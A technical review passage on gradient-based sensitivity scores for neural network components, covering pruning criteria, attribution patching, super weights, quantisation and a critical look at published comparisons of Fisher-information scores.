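$$\Delta L = g^\top\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \text{higher-order terms}$$

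where $g$ is the gradient and $H$ the Hessian of second derivatives. A first-order score keeps only the first term.

Suppose we remove Y from the running example by lowering it from 1 to 0. The first-order prediction is that A's log-probability falls by 0.60, and the true fall is 0.71. For X, the prediction is no change, but A's log-probability falls by 5.6.

### Saturation inside the network

A gradient can be close to zero because a unit's output is already near its limit. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, rises from 0 to 1 and flattens out at both ends. Suppose a unit's output is $\sigma(8c)$ and the component $c$ has the value 1. The output is 0.9997 and its gradient with respect to $c$ is 0.0027, so a first-order estimate predicts that removing $c$ (setting it to 0) will lower the output by 0.0027. The output actually falls to 0.5, a change 186 times as large.

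The second derivative is also tiny at this point, so including it raises the predicted fall only to 0.013. The softmax saturates similarly when a prediction is confident, but components inside the network can saturate even when the final prediction is uncertain.

### Curvature at a trained minimum

At a trained minimum the average gradient is zero, as in the earlier set of 20 questions whose labels matched the model's probabilities. X, Y and Z all had a SNIP score of 0 there, yet removing any of them raises the average loss:

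| Component removed | First-order prediction | Second-order prediction | True rise in average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 10.5 | 5.6 |
| Y | 0 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Z | 0 | 0.00000012 | 0.00000012 |

The second-order term ranks the components correctly, but its estimate for X is almost twice the true value because removing X is a large enough change that higher-order terms also matter.

Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1990), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, built a pruning score from this term. For a weight $w_k$ with second derivative $h_{kk}$, the score is

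$$s_k = \tfrac12\,h_{kk}\,w_k^2$$

Optimal Brain Damage leaves out the gradient term because it prunes only after training has converged. It also ignores terms beyond the second order and assumes that the effects of separate deletions add up. Computing the second derivatives $h_{kk}$ takes about as much work as computing the gradient. In the running example, the score is half the Fisher information times the square of the component's value.

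Le Cun and colleagues tested the score on a network with 2,578 parameters that read handwritten digits. Deleting parameters in order of this score raised the error much less than deleting the smallest ones first. The sum of the scores predicted the error well for roughly the first 800 deletions, or 30% of the parameters. After that, the true error was higher than predicted, which they attribute to interactions between deleted parameters becoming more important and to the later deletions involving larger parameters. With retraining, they could delete about 1,500 parameters and keep almost the same performance.

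### Components that back each other up

Suppose an output equals $a + b$ but cannot exceed 1, and components $a$ and $b$ are both 1. Each gradient is 0. Removing either component leaves the output at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0. Direct ablation, which removes components and reruns the network, avoids Taylor approximation error, but it also scores both components 0 if we remove them one at a time. Testing every pair among 10,000 components would take about 50 million runs, and some interactions involve more than two components.

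The off-diagonal entries of the Hessian describe smoother interactions. Suppose the loss is $\tfrac12(u+v-2)^2$ and both weights equal 1. Optimal Brain Damage gives each weight a score of 0.5, so it predicts a loss of 1 if we delete both, but the true loss is 2. Yet we can delete $u$ without increasing the loss if we also raise $v$ to 2.

Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, introduced Optimal Brain Surgeon, which makes such adjustments automatically. It scores a weight by the rise in loss that remains after the other weights have compensated as well as they can:

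$$s_q = \frac{w_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}}$$

In this example, each weight's score is nearly 0. After deleting one weight, the method adjusts the remaining weights and recalculates the scores, so it would not delete the second weight as if the first were still there.

Hassibi and Stork compared magnitude pruning, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon on a nine-weight network that had learned XOR, a function that equals 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Each method deleted a different weight. Only the network pruned by Optimal Brain Surgeon still computed XOR, and retraining could not repair the other two. The simpler methods sometimes deleted the correct weight when training began from other starting weights, but only Optimal Brain Surgeon did so every time. Hassibi and Stork also found large off-diagonal entries in the Hessian of every problem they studied.

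The Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights would have about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries, too many to calculate in practice. Several of the quantisation methods that Li and colleagues list in *ScaleBITS*, including SpQR and OWQ, therefore apply a similar formula within a single layer, where they can calculate the matrix from the layer's input activations. This makes the calculation feasible but omits the effect of the layer's output on the loss.

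### Averaging the gradient along a path

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed integrated gradients in 2017. The method moves the components in a straight line from a baseline $x'$, such as zero, to their current values $x$, and averages the gradient along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t(x-x')\big)\,dt$$

For a single component, the integral equals the true change in the output, however curved the function is. In practice, we approximate it with a limited number of points. For the saturated unit, the gradients at $c$ = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 average 0.4996, close to the true change of 0.4997.

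When several components move together, the method divides the total change among them. In the capped-sum example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so $a$ and $b$ each score 0.5. These scores show that both matter, but removing either one alone has an effect of 0. The scores also depend on the baseline. With black as the baseline, a black pixel always scores 0, so the problem of the black ball remains.

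Each point on the path requires its own forward and backward pass. One path can cover all the pixels of an image, but estimating the separate effect of each internal component requires a path for every component, which takes much more computation.

### Gradient estimates against real interventions

Researchers who study how language models work internally often use activation patching, which gives a component the value it has on a different prompt. For example, they can run a prompt that asks for Barcelona's country, replace one neuron's activation with its value from a prompt about Beijing, and measure how far the probability of "Spain" falls. Each replacement takes a forward pass, and Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

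Attribution patching replaces these experiments with a first-order estimate:

$$\hat I(n) = (n' - n)^\top\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial n}$$

Here $n$ is the component's activation on the original prompt and $n'$ is its activation on the other. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for all components. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) compared these estimates with real patching in Pythia language models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Attribution patching found the most influential components with less computation than the alternatives tested, such as patching random subsets.

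It also missed some important components. This is a more serious problem than false alarms, because researchers can check the components with the highest estimates by actually patching them, but they never get to those with low estimates. Kramár and colleagues identified two causes of these misses.

Saturated attention is one cause of error. A transformer sets how much each position in a text draws on the others by comparing vectors called queries and keys, then applying a softmax. If one position already has nearly all the attention, the gradient for a query or key is close to zero, even when replacing that vector with its value from the other prompt would redirect the attention. The improved method, AtP\*, recalculates the attention softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two extra forward passes.

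The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is +5 and the indirect effect is −4.5, so the true total is 0.5. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 11%, the estimate drops to 0.005. AtP\* therefore blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the estimates. This takes up to one extra backward pass per layer. The correction helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to be prompt-specific.

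Later components may also compensate for a patched one, so even the true effect of patching it is small. Better gradient estimates cannot correct this, because the measured effect already includes the compensation.

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the size of attribution patching's errors across 14 combinations of model and task. Most of the error came from curvature in the rest of the network rather than at the component itself. The two kinds of curvature had a correlation of only 0.04, so a correction based on the component's own activation function made the estimates worse.

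Zhang and Wang instead add the second-order term for the whole network, $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$. An extra backward pass can compute the product $H\delta$ without building the Hessian $H$. They can also split the change into several steps and correct each one. The table gives the average error for the five most influential components, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the names task, the model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to".

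| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five corrected steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Too expensive |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | Too expensive |

A single correction doubled the error for Pythia-410M because the change was too large for a second-order approximation. On factual questions, where the second prompt contained a random token, even five steps removed little of the error. For the 8-billion-parameter model, integrated gradients would have taken about 25 days per task on one graphics processor, because every attention head (a unit that computes one pattern of attention) needs its own path. A single correction took 2.4 to 28.7 hours on the larger models.

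The errors can change which components appear important. One attention head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. The correction moved it up to 12th. Zhang and Wang did not include AtP\* in the comparison, so their results do not show how much of the error it would have removed.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, tested whether the highest-scoring parts work as a group. They kept only the highest-scoring connections between components, replaced the rest with values from another prompt, and compared the result with the full model. The score averages the discrepancy over many group sizes, so 0 is best:

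| Task and model | Random choice | Gradient at one point | Integrated gradients (inputs) | Integrated gradients (activations) | Exact patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Names, Qwen-2.5 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Simple multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| Simple multiple choice, Llama 3.1 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 | Not run |
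| ARC Challenge, Llama 3.1 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 | Not run |

One version of integrated gradients averages gradients along a path of model inputs, and the other does so along a path of internal activations. The input version, which used five steps, was the best method on average across the benchmark. But the plain gradient did better on both multiple-choice tasks with Llama 3.1, so averaging along a path does not always improve results.

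Exact patching did much worse than the gradient estimates on Qwen-2.5, although it measures each connection's effect without approximation. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow, which may explain part of the difference. They also note that it tests each connection separately and can therefore mispredict what happens when many change together. The gradient methods share this limitation, so this limitation alone does not explain why they did better.

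### Super weights

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one weight of Llama-7B to zero. Mean accuracy on seven tasks fell from 70.1% to 35.1%, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211. Setting the 7,000 largest other weights to zero reduced accuracy only to 69.2%. The single weight, which they call a "super weight", is in an early layer, where it multiplies a large activation and produces an enormous one that persists through the later layers. Restoring that activation after removing the weight recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy.

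A gradient score should rank the super weight highly among the weights that lead to the same neuron. On a single token, weight times gradient ranks these weights as Wanda does, by the size of each weight and its incoming activation. Both are unusually large for the super weight. Its rank in the whole network is harder to predict, because a small change in the neuron's output could have little effect on the loss if later layers are saturated. When Yu and colleagues multiplied super weights by factors between 0 and 3, some increases improved accuracy slightly, whereas removal ruined the model. The loss may therefore change slowly near the weight's current value, even though it rises sharply further away.

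The published evidence on gradient rankings is indirect. SqueezeLLM, a quantisation method that estimates sensitivity from squared gradients, protects the 0.05% of weights with the highest estimated sensitivity. Yu and colleagues found that this group always included the super weights. But 0.05% of Llama-7B is more than 3 million weights, so the finding doesn't show how high the super weights rank within the group.

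A weight's size alone is a poor guide to the effect of removing it. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models using the positions published by Yu and colleagues. In five other models, removing the two largest weights had no measurable effect. They did not search those five models, which may still contain super weights, for the large activations that reveal them. One of the five was Llama 3.2 3B, which Datta and colleagues crippled by removing weights with a high product of weight and gradient. That experiment removed about 1,500 weights instead of two, so it does not show how much using the gradient helped.

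The measured damage also depends on the metric. In OLMo-7B, removing two super weights raised perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on the ARC-Easy questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. Subramanian and colleagues point out that a model can still choose among four fixed answers after largely losing the ability to generate text.

### Rounding to a few bits

Recent papers on quantisation differ on whether to use first or second derivatives, and the answer depends partly on whether we calculate them on the original or the quantised model. Li and colleagues compared predicted and true changes in loss for whole layers of a language model. Gradients from the original model did not rank the layers meaningfully. Gradients from the quantised model ranked them correctly but tended to overestimate the changes.

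A single weight with a loss of $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$ shows how this can happen. Training sets the weight to 1, where the gradient is 0, and rounding moves it to 0.8, which raises the loss by 0.02. The gradient at 1 predicts no change in the loss. The gradient at 0.8 is −0.2, so it predicts that restoring the weight to 1 would lower the loss by 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. This estimate is twice the true value, but the factor of two is the same for every weight with a quadratic loss, so the ranking is still correct.

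*SignRoundV2* (2025) also argues against dropping the gradient, on the grounds that the zero-gradient assumption fails when quantisation causes a large loss. It multiplies the gradient by the rounding error. *RateQuant* (2026) instead averages squared gradients and uses them to decide how precisely to store the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results so that a language model need not reprocess earlier text. At an average of 3.5 bits, this gave a perplexity 1.07 lower than choosing the precision by activation size. Computing the scores for Qwen3-8B took about 1.6 seconds.

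*LIRQuant* (2026) uses the distance between a component's original and quantised outputs as its objective. This distance is smallest when the outputs are equal, so its gradient at the original weights is zero. The derivation also assumes that the rounding errors of different channels are independent and average zero, so their interactions cancel on average. This assumption is more plausible for rounding than for pruning, because deleting a weight $w$ always changes it by $-w$, with no randomness to make the interactions cancel.

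## What direct comparisons of the scores have found

To test a sensitivity score directly, researchers disturb the components it ranks highest and measure how much accuracy the model loses. If two scores select the same number of components, the one whose selection causes the larger loss is better at finding fragile components. Dai and colleagues ran such tests on pixels and embedding dimensions, comparing FI with the predicted-class gradient norm, which they call the Jacobian norm, and with the version of saliency that uses the sign rule. They did not test the full Jacobian norm of Novak and colleagues or the plain saliency map.

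### Masking ten pixels

The pixel test used MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images. Dai and colleagues masked either the ten highest-scoring pixels in each image or, as a control, ten random pixels, and measured accuracy on four types of question. The table gives the accuracy on action-recognition questions and the mean over all four types.

| Pixels masked | Qwen-VL, actions | Qwen-VL, mean | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, actions | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, mean | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, actions | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, mean |
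|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.814 | 0.733 | 0.890 | 0.931 | 0.890 | 0.931 |
| Random | 0.812 | 0.732 | 0.882 | 0.925 | 0.891 | 0.928 |
| Highest saliency (sign rule) | 0.782 | 0.705 | 0.745 | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.790 |
| Highest gradient norm | 0.668 | 0.691 | 0.731 | 0.759 | 0.778 | 0.779 |
| Highest FI | 0.320 | 0.452 | 0.720 | 0.740 | 0.768 | 0.759 |

On the two newer models, masking components chosen by any of the three scores did far more damage than random masking, and the differences between the scores were small. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, mean accuracy was at least 0.155 lower than with random masking, and it differed by only 0.03 between the best and worst scores.

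Qwen-VL, an older model, is the exception. Masking by FI lowered its mean accuracy by 0.28, while masking by gradient norm lowered it by about 0.04. Masking the pixels with the highest gradient norm raised accuracy on attribute recognition from 0.549 to 0.587 and on celebrity recognition from 0.882 to 0.906. The gradient was evidently a poor guide to masking in this model, but FI's large advantage is hard to explain from the published formula, which gives most pixels almost the same score.

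The two newer models have identical accuracies before masking, to three decimal places, on all four types of question, which suggests a copying error. On questions about the function of objects, their accuracies after masking are also identical for each of the three scores. On the other types, the 7B model's lead over the 3B model after masking is nearly the same whichever score is used to choose the pixels. For actions, it is 0.048 with FI and 0.047 with each of the others. Whatever the cause, the two models should not count as independent confirmations.

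The size of the disturbance is uncertain too. The first version of the paper gives the same Qwen-VL results but describes the masked areas as patches rather than pixels. If a patch is 14 pixels square, ten patches cover 1,960 pixels. The first version also includes a fifth type of question, comparing attributes, which the published version leaves out. On those questions, masking by gradient norm lowered accuracy more than masking by FI (to 0.43 versus 0.46).

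Masking can also change a prediction simply because the image no longer resembles the training data. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) identifies this as the main problem with existing tests, because predictions then change even when the removed pixels are random. Random masking had almost no effect in Dai and colleagues' experiment, so the problem was small for scattered pixels. But high-scoring pixels may be adjacent and form a visible spot, so ten random adjacent pixels would have been a fairer control.

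The replacement colour also matters. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that replacement values that remove information more effectively also make images less natural. None of the three scores depends on the replacement. A black mask changes a white pixel greatly and a black pixel not at all, even if both have the same gradient. Attribution patching multiplies the gradient by the actual change, so it would have been a useful addition to the comparison.

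Dai and colleagues also tried different prompts with the picture of the ocean food web. Asking Qwen-VL to consider every detail shifted the pixels' FI upwards, and asking it to focus on entities and relationships shifted it downwards. Even with the second prompt, masking two pixels made the answer wrong. They conclude that the prompt affects the model's stability when the image changes. But the highest possible FI rises as the model's confidence falls, so a prompt that merely made the model less certain could raise the FI of most pixels.

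### Disturbing embedding dimensions

For text-only models, Dai and colleagues selected the top 0.1% of embedding dimensions by each score and shifted them in the direction that lowers the log-probability of the predicted answer. They also tested SNIP, which they had left out of the pixel test. The table gives mean accuracy on four subjects from MMLU, a set of four-choice exam questions.

| Dimensions disturbed | Pythia-1B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
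|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.290 | 0.767 | 0.823 |
| Random | 0.288 | 0.760 | 0.818 |
| Highest SNIP | 0.262 | 0.669 | 0.746 |
| Highest saliency (sign rule) | 0.251 | 0.627 | 0.745 |
| Highest gradient norm | 0.245 | 0.623 | 0.746 |
| Highest FI | 0.240 | 0.608 | 0.737 |

On Qwen2.5-7B, selecting by any of the four scores lowered accuracy by at least 0.072 more than selecting at random, and the results for the four scores were within 0.009 of one another, so most of the benefit came from using a gradient at all. The sign rule did little harm here, probably because the test used only the very top of the ranking. Even if the rule sets half the scores to zero, many of the largest derivatives remain.

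SNIP did noticeably worse than the others on Qwen2.5-3B, partly because of one subject, business, where accuracy was 0.783 with SNIP and 0.805 with random selection. The test may also put SNIP at a disadvantage, because its score suits percentage changes but the attack adds a step to each dimension.

The attack should favour the gradient norm. For a push of fixed length $\epsilon$ along the gradient of a selected set $S$, the predicted answer's log-probability falls to first order by

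$$\epsilon\sqrt{\sum_{i\in S} g_i^2}$$

where $g_i$ is its derivative with respect to dimension $i$. This is largest when $S$ contains the largest derivatives, which are exactly the ones that the gradient norm selects. FI therefore can't lower this log-probability further to first order. If its small advantage in accuracy is real, it must come from the finite size of the push or from the way probability spreads among the other answers.

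Finding a component like X in the running example also doesn't improve a score's result on the attack test. The derivative of A's log-probability with respect to X is 0, so an attack on X alone has no direction to push it. An attack on Y with a step of 0.15 lowers A's logit by 0.15 and changes the answer to B. The test would therefore rate Y as fragile and X as harmless, although X needs a change of only 0.027 to change the answer.

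The table has no error bars. On Qwen2.5-7B, FI's lead over the next best score ranged from 0.002 in geography to 0.008 in business. On a test with 200 questions, even the largest of these gaps would be fewer than two answers. But FI gave the lowest accuracy in all 24 combinations of model and subject or question type in the published pixel and embedding tests. This consistency is better evidence for an advantage than any single gap.

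The results are less uniform in the first version of the paper, which includes three smaller Pythia models that the published version omits. On these models, FI reduced accuracy the most in 9 of 12 cases. For Pythia-70M, saliency reduced accuracy in business to 0.002, while FI reduced it to 0.110. Dai and colleagues describe this result as a sign that saliency is unstable, although by the paper's criterion, lower accuracy means that a score has found more sensitive dimensions.

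### What a fall in accuracy can show

Accuracy falls by the share of answers that change from right to wrong, minus the share that change from wrong to right. Suppose a disturbance changes every answer to one of the other three choices at random. If the original accuracy was $a$, all the correct answers become wrong and a third of the wrong answers become correct, so the new accuracy is

$$\frac{1-a}{3}$$

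A model that guesses would stay at 0.25 accuracy even if all its answers changed. Pythia-1B began at 0.290, and the formula gives 0.237, close to the 0.240 measured after the FI-guided attack. The measured accuracy could mean that nearly every answer changed, or that only 5% went from right to wrong and the rest stayed the same. For Qwen2.5-7B, the formula gives 0.059, so its measured accuracy of 0.737 is far from a complete collapse.

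Counting changed predictions would remove part of this ambiguity. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) uses the probability that the predicted class changes, regardless of how much the class probabilities shift. This measure also counts changes from one wrong answer to another, which accuracy misses.

Neither accuracy nor the flip rate detects shifts in probability among the choices that the model does not select. If probability shifts from C to B but A remains the most probable, both measures stay the same, even though the answer may now be close to changing. The experiments therefore do not test Dai and colleagues' explanation for FI's advantage, which is that FI takes account of all the choices. Testing it would require recording the probability of every choice before and after each disturbance.

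### Removing weights

The evidence on weights comes from setting those with the highest FI to zero. Dai and colleagues removed 1% of a Qwen model's weights this way, and its accuracy on geography questions from MMLU fell below random guessing. Removing 5% at random made little difference. LLaVA-1.5-13B, a model that also takes images, was less fragile. Removing the 3% of its weights with the highest FI left accuracy only 0.02 to 0.05 lower than removing 3% at random, but at 15% the difference grew to between 0.31 and 0.43.

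They also tested five models on writing longer responses. One of the measures, ROUGE-1, compares the words in a response with those in the model's response before the removal, so 1 means complete overlap. The results for Llama2-13B were:

| Weights removed | Highest FI | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.52 | 0.59 ± 0.02 |
| 8% | 0.40 | 0.43 ± 0.06 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.68 ± 0.01 |
| 12% | 0.05 | 0.19 ± 0.03 |

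The error bars cover only random removal. At 8%, the difference between the columns is smaller than the error bar. At 10%, the difference is very large, but random removal seems to do less damage than at 6%. The model's win rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo has the same odd pattern, at 0.41, 0.34, 0.42 and 0.08 for the four levels of random removal. Removing more weights should do more damage on average, so the 10% result needs checking. Across all five models, both measures and all four levels, removing high-FI weights did more damage than random removal in 38 of 40 comparisons.

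These experiments show that FI finds important weights, but not that it finds them better than a score that takes less compute. They compare FI only with random removal, not with weight size, SNIP, Wanda or the gradient norm. The first version of the paper describes the control as a random selection from the weights with lower FI. Removing those weights is somewhat safer than removing weights at random from the whole model, particularly if very few weights are essential.

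Datta and colleagues compared several scores by removing weights. Weight times gradient outperformed either factor alone in Llama 3.2 3B, and also in Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B with at most two weights per million removed. In one example, they removed 8,000 weights from Qwen3-4B and asked it how much each of four siblings would receive from an equal split of $20. The model repeated the name "Greg" over and over when they chose the weights by the absolute value of the product, but still correctly answered $5 when they chose the same number by gradient or size alone.

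The 1% in Dai and colleagues' experiment is 20,000 times the share that was enough for Llama 3.2 3B, which was one in two million. The models and tasks differ, so this does not prove that weight times gradient finds fragile weights better than FI, but it does mean that FI can't be called the better method until the two are compared directly.

### Protecting weights in a merged model

Researchers have also used FI to choose which weights to leave unchanged when merging two specialised models, such as one for mathematics and one for medicine. The largest gain came with TIES, a merging method that first discards some of each model's changes from their common base model, then keeps the larger change where the two models conflict. When Dai and colleagues protected high-FI weights from being discarded, mean accuracy rose from 0.581 to 0.595. Protecting them at the second step raised it only to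 0.584. The best merged model still scored well below the separate specialists, which reached 0.616 in mathematics and 0.724 in health.

The share of weights to protect was chosen on validation data from ten values between 1% and 10%. Protecting more weights raised accuracy at first, then lowered it. The protected versions therefore had an extra setting to tune, which could account for part of their small gains. The comparison also lacks a version that protects random weights or weights selected by another score, so it can't show whether the gains come from choosing weights by FI or just from keeping some original weights intact.

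### Finding unusual images

*Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* compared FI with the gradient norm on a different task, finding outliers in a training set. The researchers made 3,000 artificial outliers by overlapping two MNIST digits from different classes and randomly labelling each image as one of the two digits. They added 2,700 of these to the 54,000 ordinary training images and the other 300 to the validation set, then trained their two image classifiers for another 50 passes through the data. A good score should rank the artificial outliers highest.

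They evaluated the rankings with two kinds of curve. A ROC curve plots the share of outliers found against the share of ordinary images wrongly flagged. A precision-recall curve plots the share of flagged images that are outliers against the share of outliers found. The ROC curves of FI and the gradient norm almost overlapped, but FI had clearly better precision-recall curves.

The two results are compatible because outliers are rare. Suppose a score flags 2,000 of the 2,700 outliers. If it also flags 1% of the ordinary images, that adds 540 false alarms, and 79% of the flagged images are outliers. If it flags 2%, with 1,080 false alarms, the precision drops to 65%. A one-point difference in the false positive rate is hardly visible on a ROC curve.

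Ranking the images by their loss alone should work just as well as ranking them by FI, because the experiment perturbs the whole image and uses the correct label, and in that case FI ranks images exactly as the loss does. The experiment therefore effectively compares the loss with the length of its gradient.

The loss has an advantage over the input-gradient norm when the network is confidently wrong. The length of the loss's gradient with respect to the logits depends mainly on $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label. As $p$ falls from 0.1 to 0.001, $1-p$ rises only from 0.9 to 0.999, while the loss triples from 2.3 to 6.9. Among badly misclassified images, the input-gradient norm therefore depends mainly on how steeply the logits respond to the pixels, which varies between images for reasons unrelated to whether the label is wrong.

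### Comparisons by other researchers

Other recent comparisons leave FI out, but they do test gradients, weight sizes and products of the two. Datta and colleagues used such scores to choose which groups of weights to keep at 16 bits while rounding the rest to four. They then measured the percentage of programming problems that the model solved at the first attempt, averaged over two test sets and two shares of protected weights:

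| Score used to choose the groups | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 29.2 ± 2.4 | 52.3 ± 0.2 |
| Weight size | 29.7 ± 1.7 | 52.7 ± 0.4 |
| Optimal Brain Surgeon | 34.8 ± 0.5 | 52.4 ± 1.5 |
| Weight times gradient | 35.2 ± 1.6 | 53.3 ± 1.3 |
| Both of the last two combined | 36.1 ± 0.4 | 53.6 ± 0.2 |

The ranges are standard errors over three runs. For Llama, selecting weights by the product was clearly better than selecting them at random or by size, but its lead over Optimal Brain Surgeon was well within the error. For Gemma, most of the differences were too small to rank the methods. So although the product was very effective at identifying a few essential weights, it was only one of several reasonable choices for protecting larger groups.

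The type of test can also hide differences. *Attribution-Guided and Coverage-Maximized Pruning for Structural MoE Compression* (2026) prunes channels in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks. Its comparison of channel scores includes multiple-choice science questions (ARC Challenge), mathematics problems (GSM8K) and programming tasks (HumanEval):

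| Channel score | ARC Challenge | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 39.0 | 51.7 | 26.8 |
| Weight times gradient | 39.2 | 41.5 | 24.4 |
| Weight | 38.0 | 25.9 | 18.9 |

The scores differed by at most 1.2 points on the multiple-choice questions but by almost 26 points on the mathematics problems, where a score based on activations did best, at 58.2. Multiple-choice accuracy may therefore be too insensitive to separate scores that differ substantially on longer answers. Dai and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions to compare FI with the other gradient scores on language models.

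Scores do not always beat random selection. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) used scores to choose which parameters to train when adapting a language model. Weight size beat random selection in three of four settings, Wanda in two, and Fisher information scores for whole rows of weights in two. The result therefore depends on the unit being scored as well as the formula.

*Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) provides the clearest independent support for Dai and colleagues' concern about scale. Attention in a transformer depends on the product of the query and key weights, so multiplying the query weights by $c$ and dividing the key weights by $c$ leaves every output the same. But it also divides the query gradients by $c$ and multiplies the key gradients by $c$. Kim could change which heads had the largest gradients by choosing a different $c$ for each head.

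Kim applied this to ELECTRA, a transformer trained here to classify text by sentiment. Two versions made identical predictions before pruning. Kim then removed 22 heads from each according to the raw gradient ranking. The selections differed in only four heads, but one version had an accuracy of 50.92% and the other 94.84%. The rescaling was deliberate, but the rankings also changed under the mildest rescalings Kim tested.

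Like a change of units, this rescaling does not affect the product of weight and gradient. It does not affect gradients with respect to pixels either, because they depend only on the function the network computes. FI's insensitivity to the scale of the weights therefore gives it no advantage in Dai and colleagues' pixel test. Their weight-removal experiments could have tested for that advantage, but they did not include the gradient norm.
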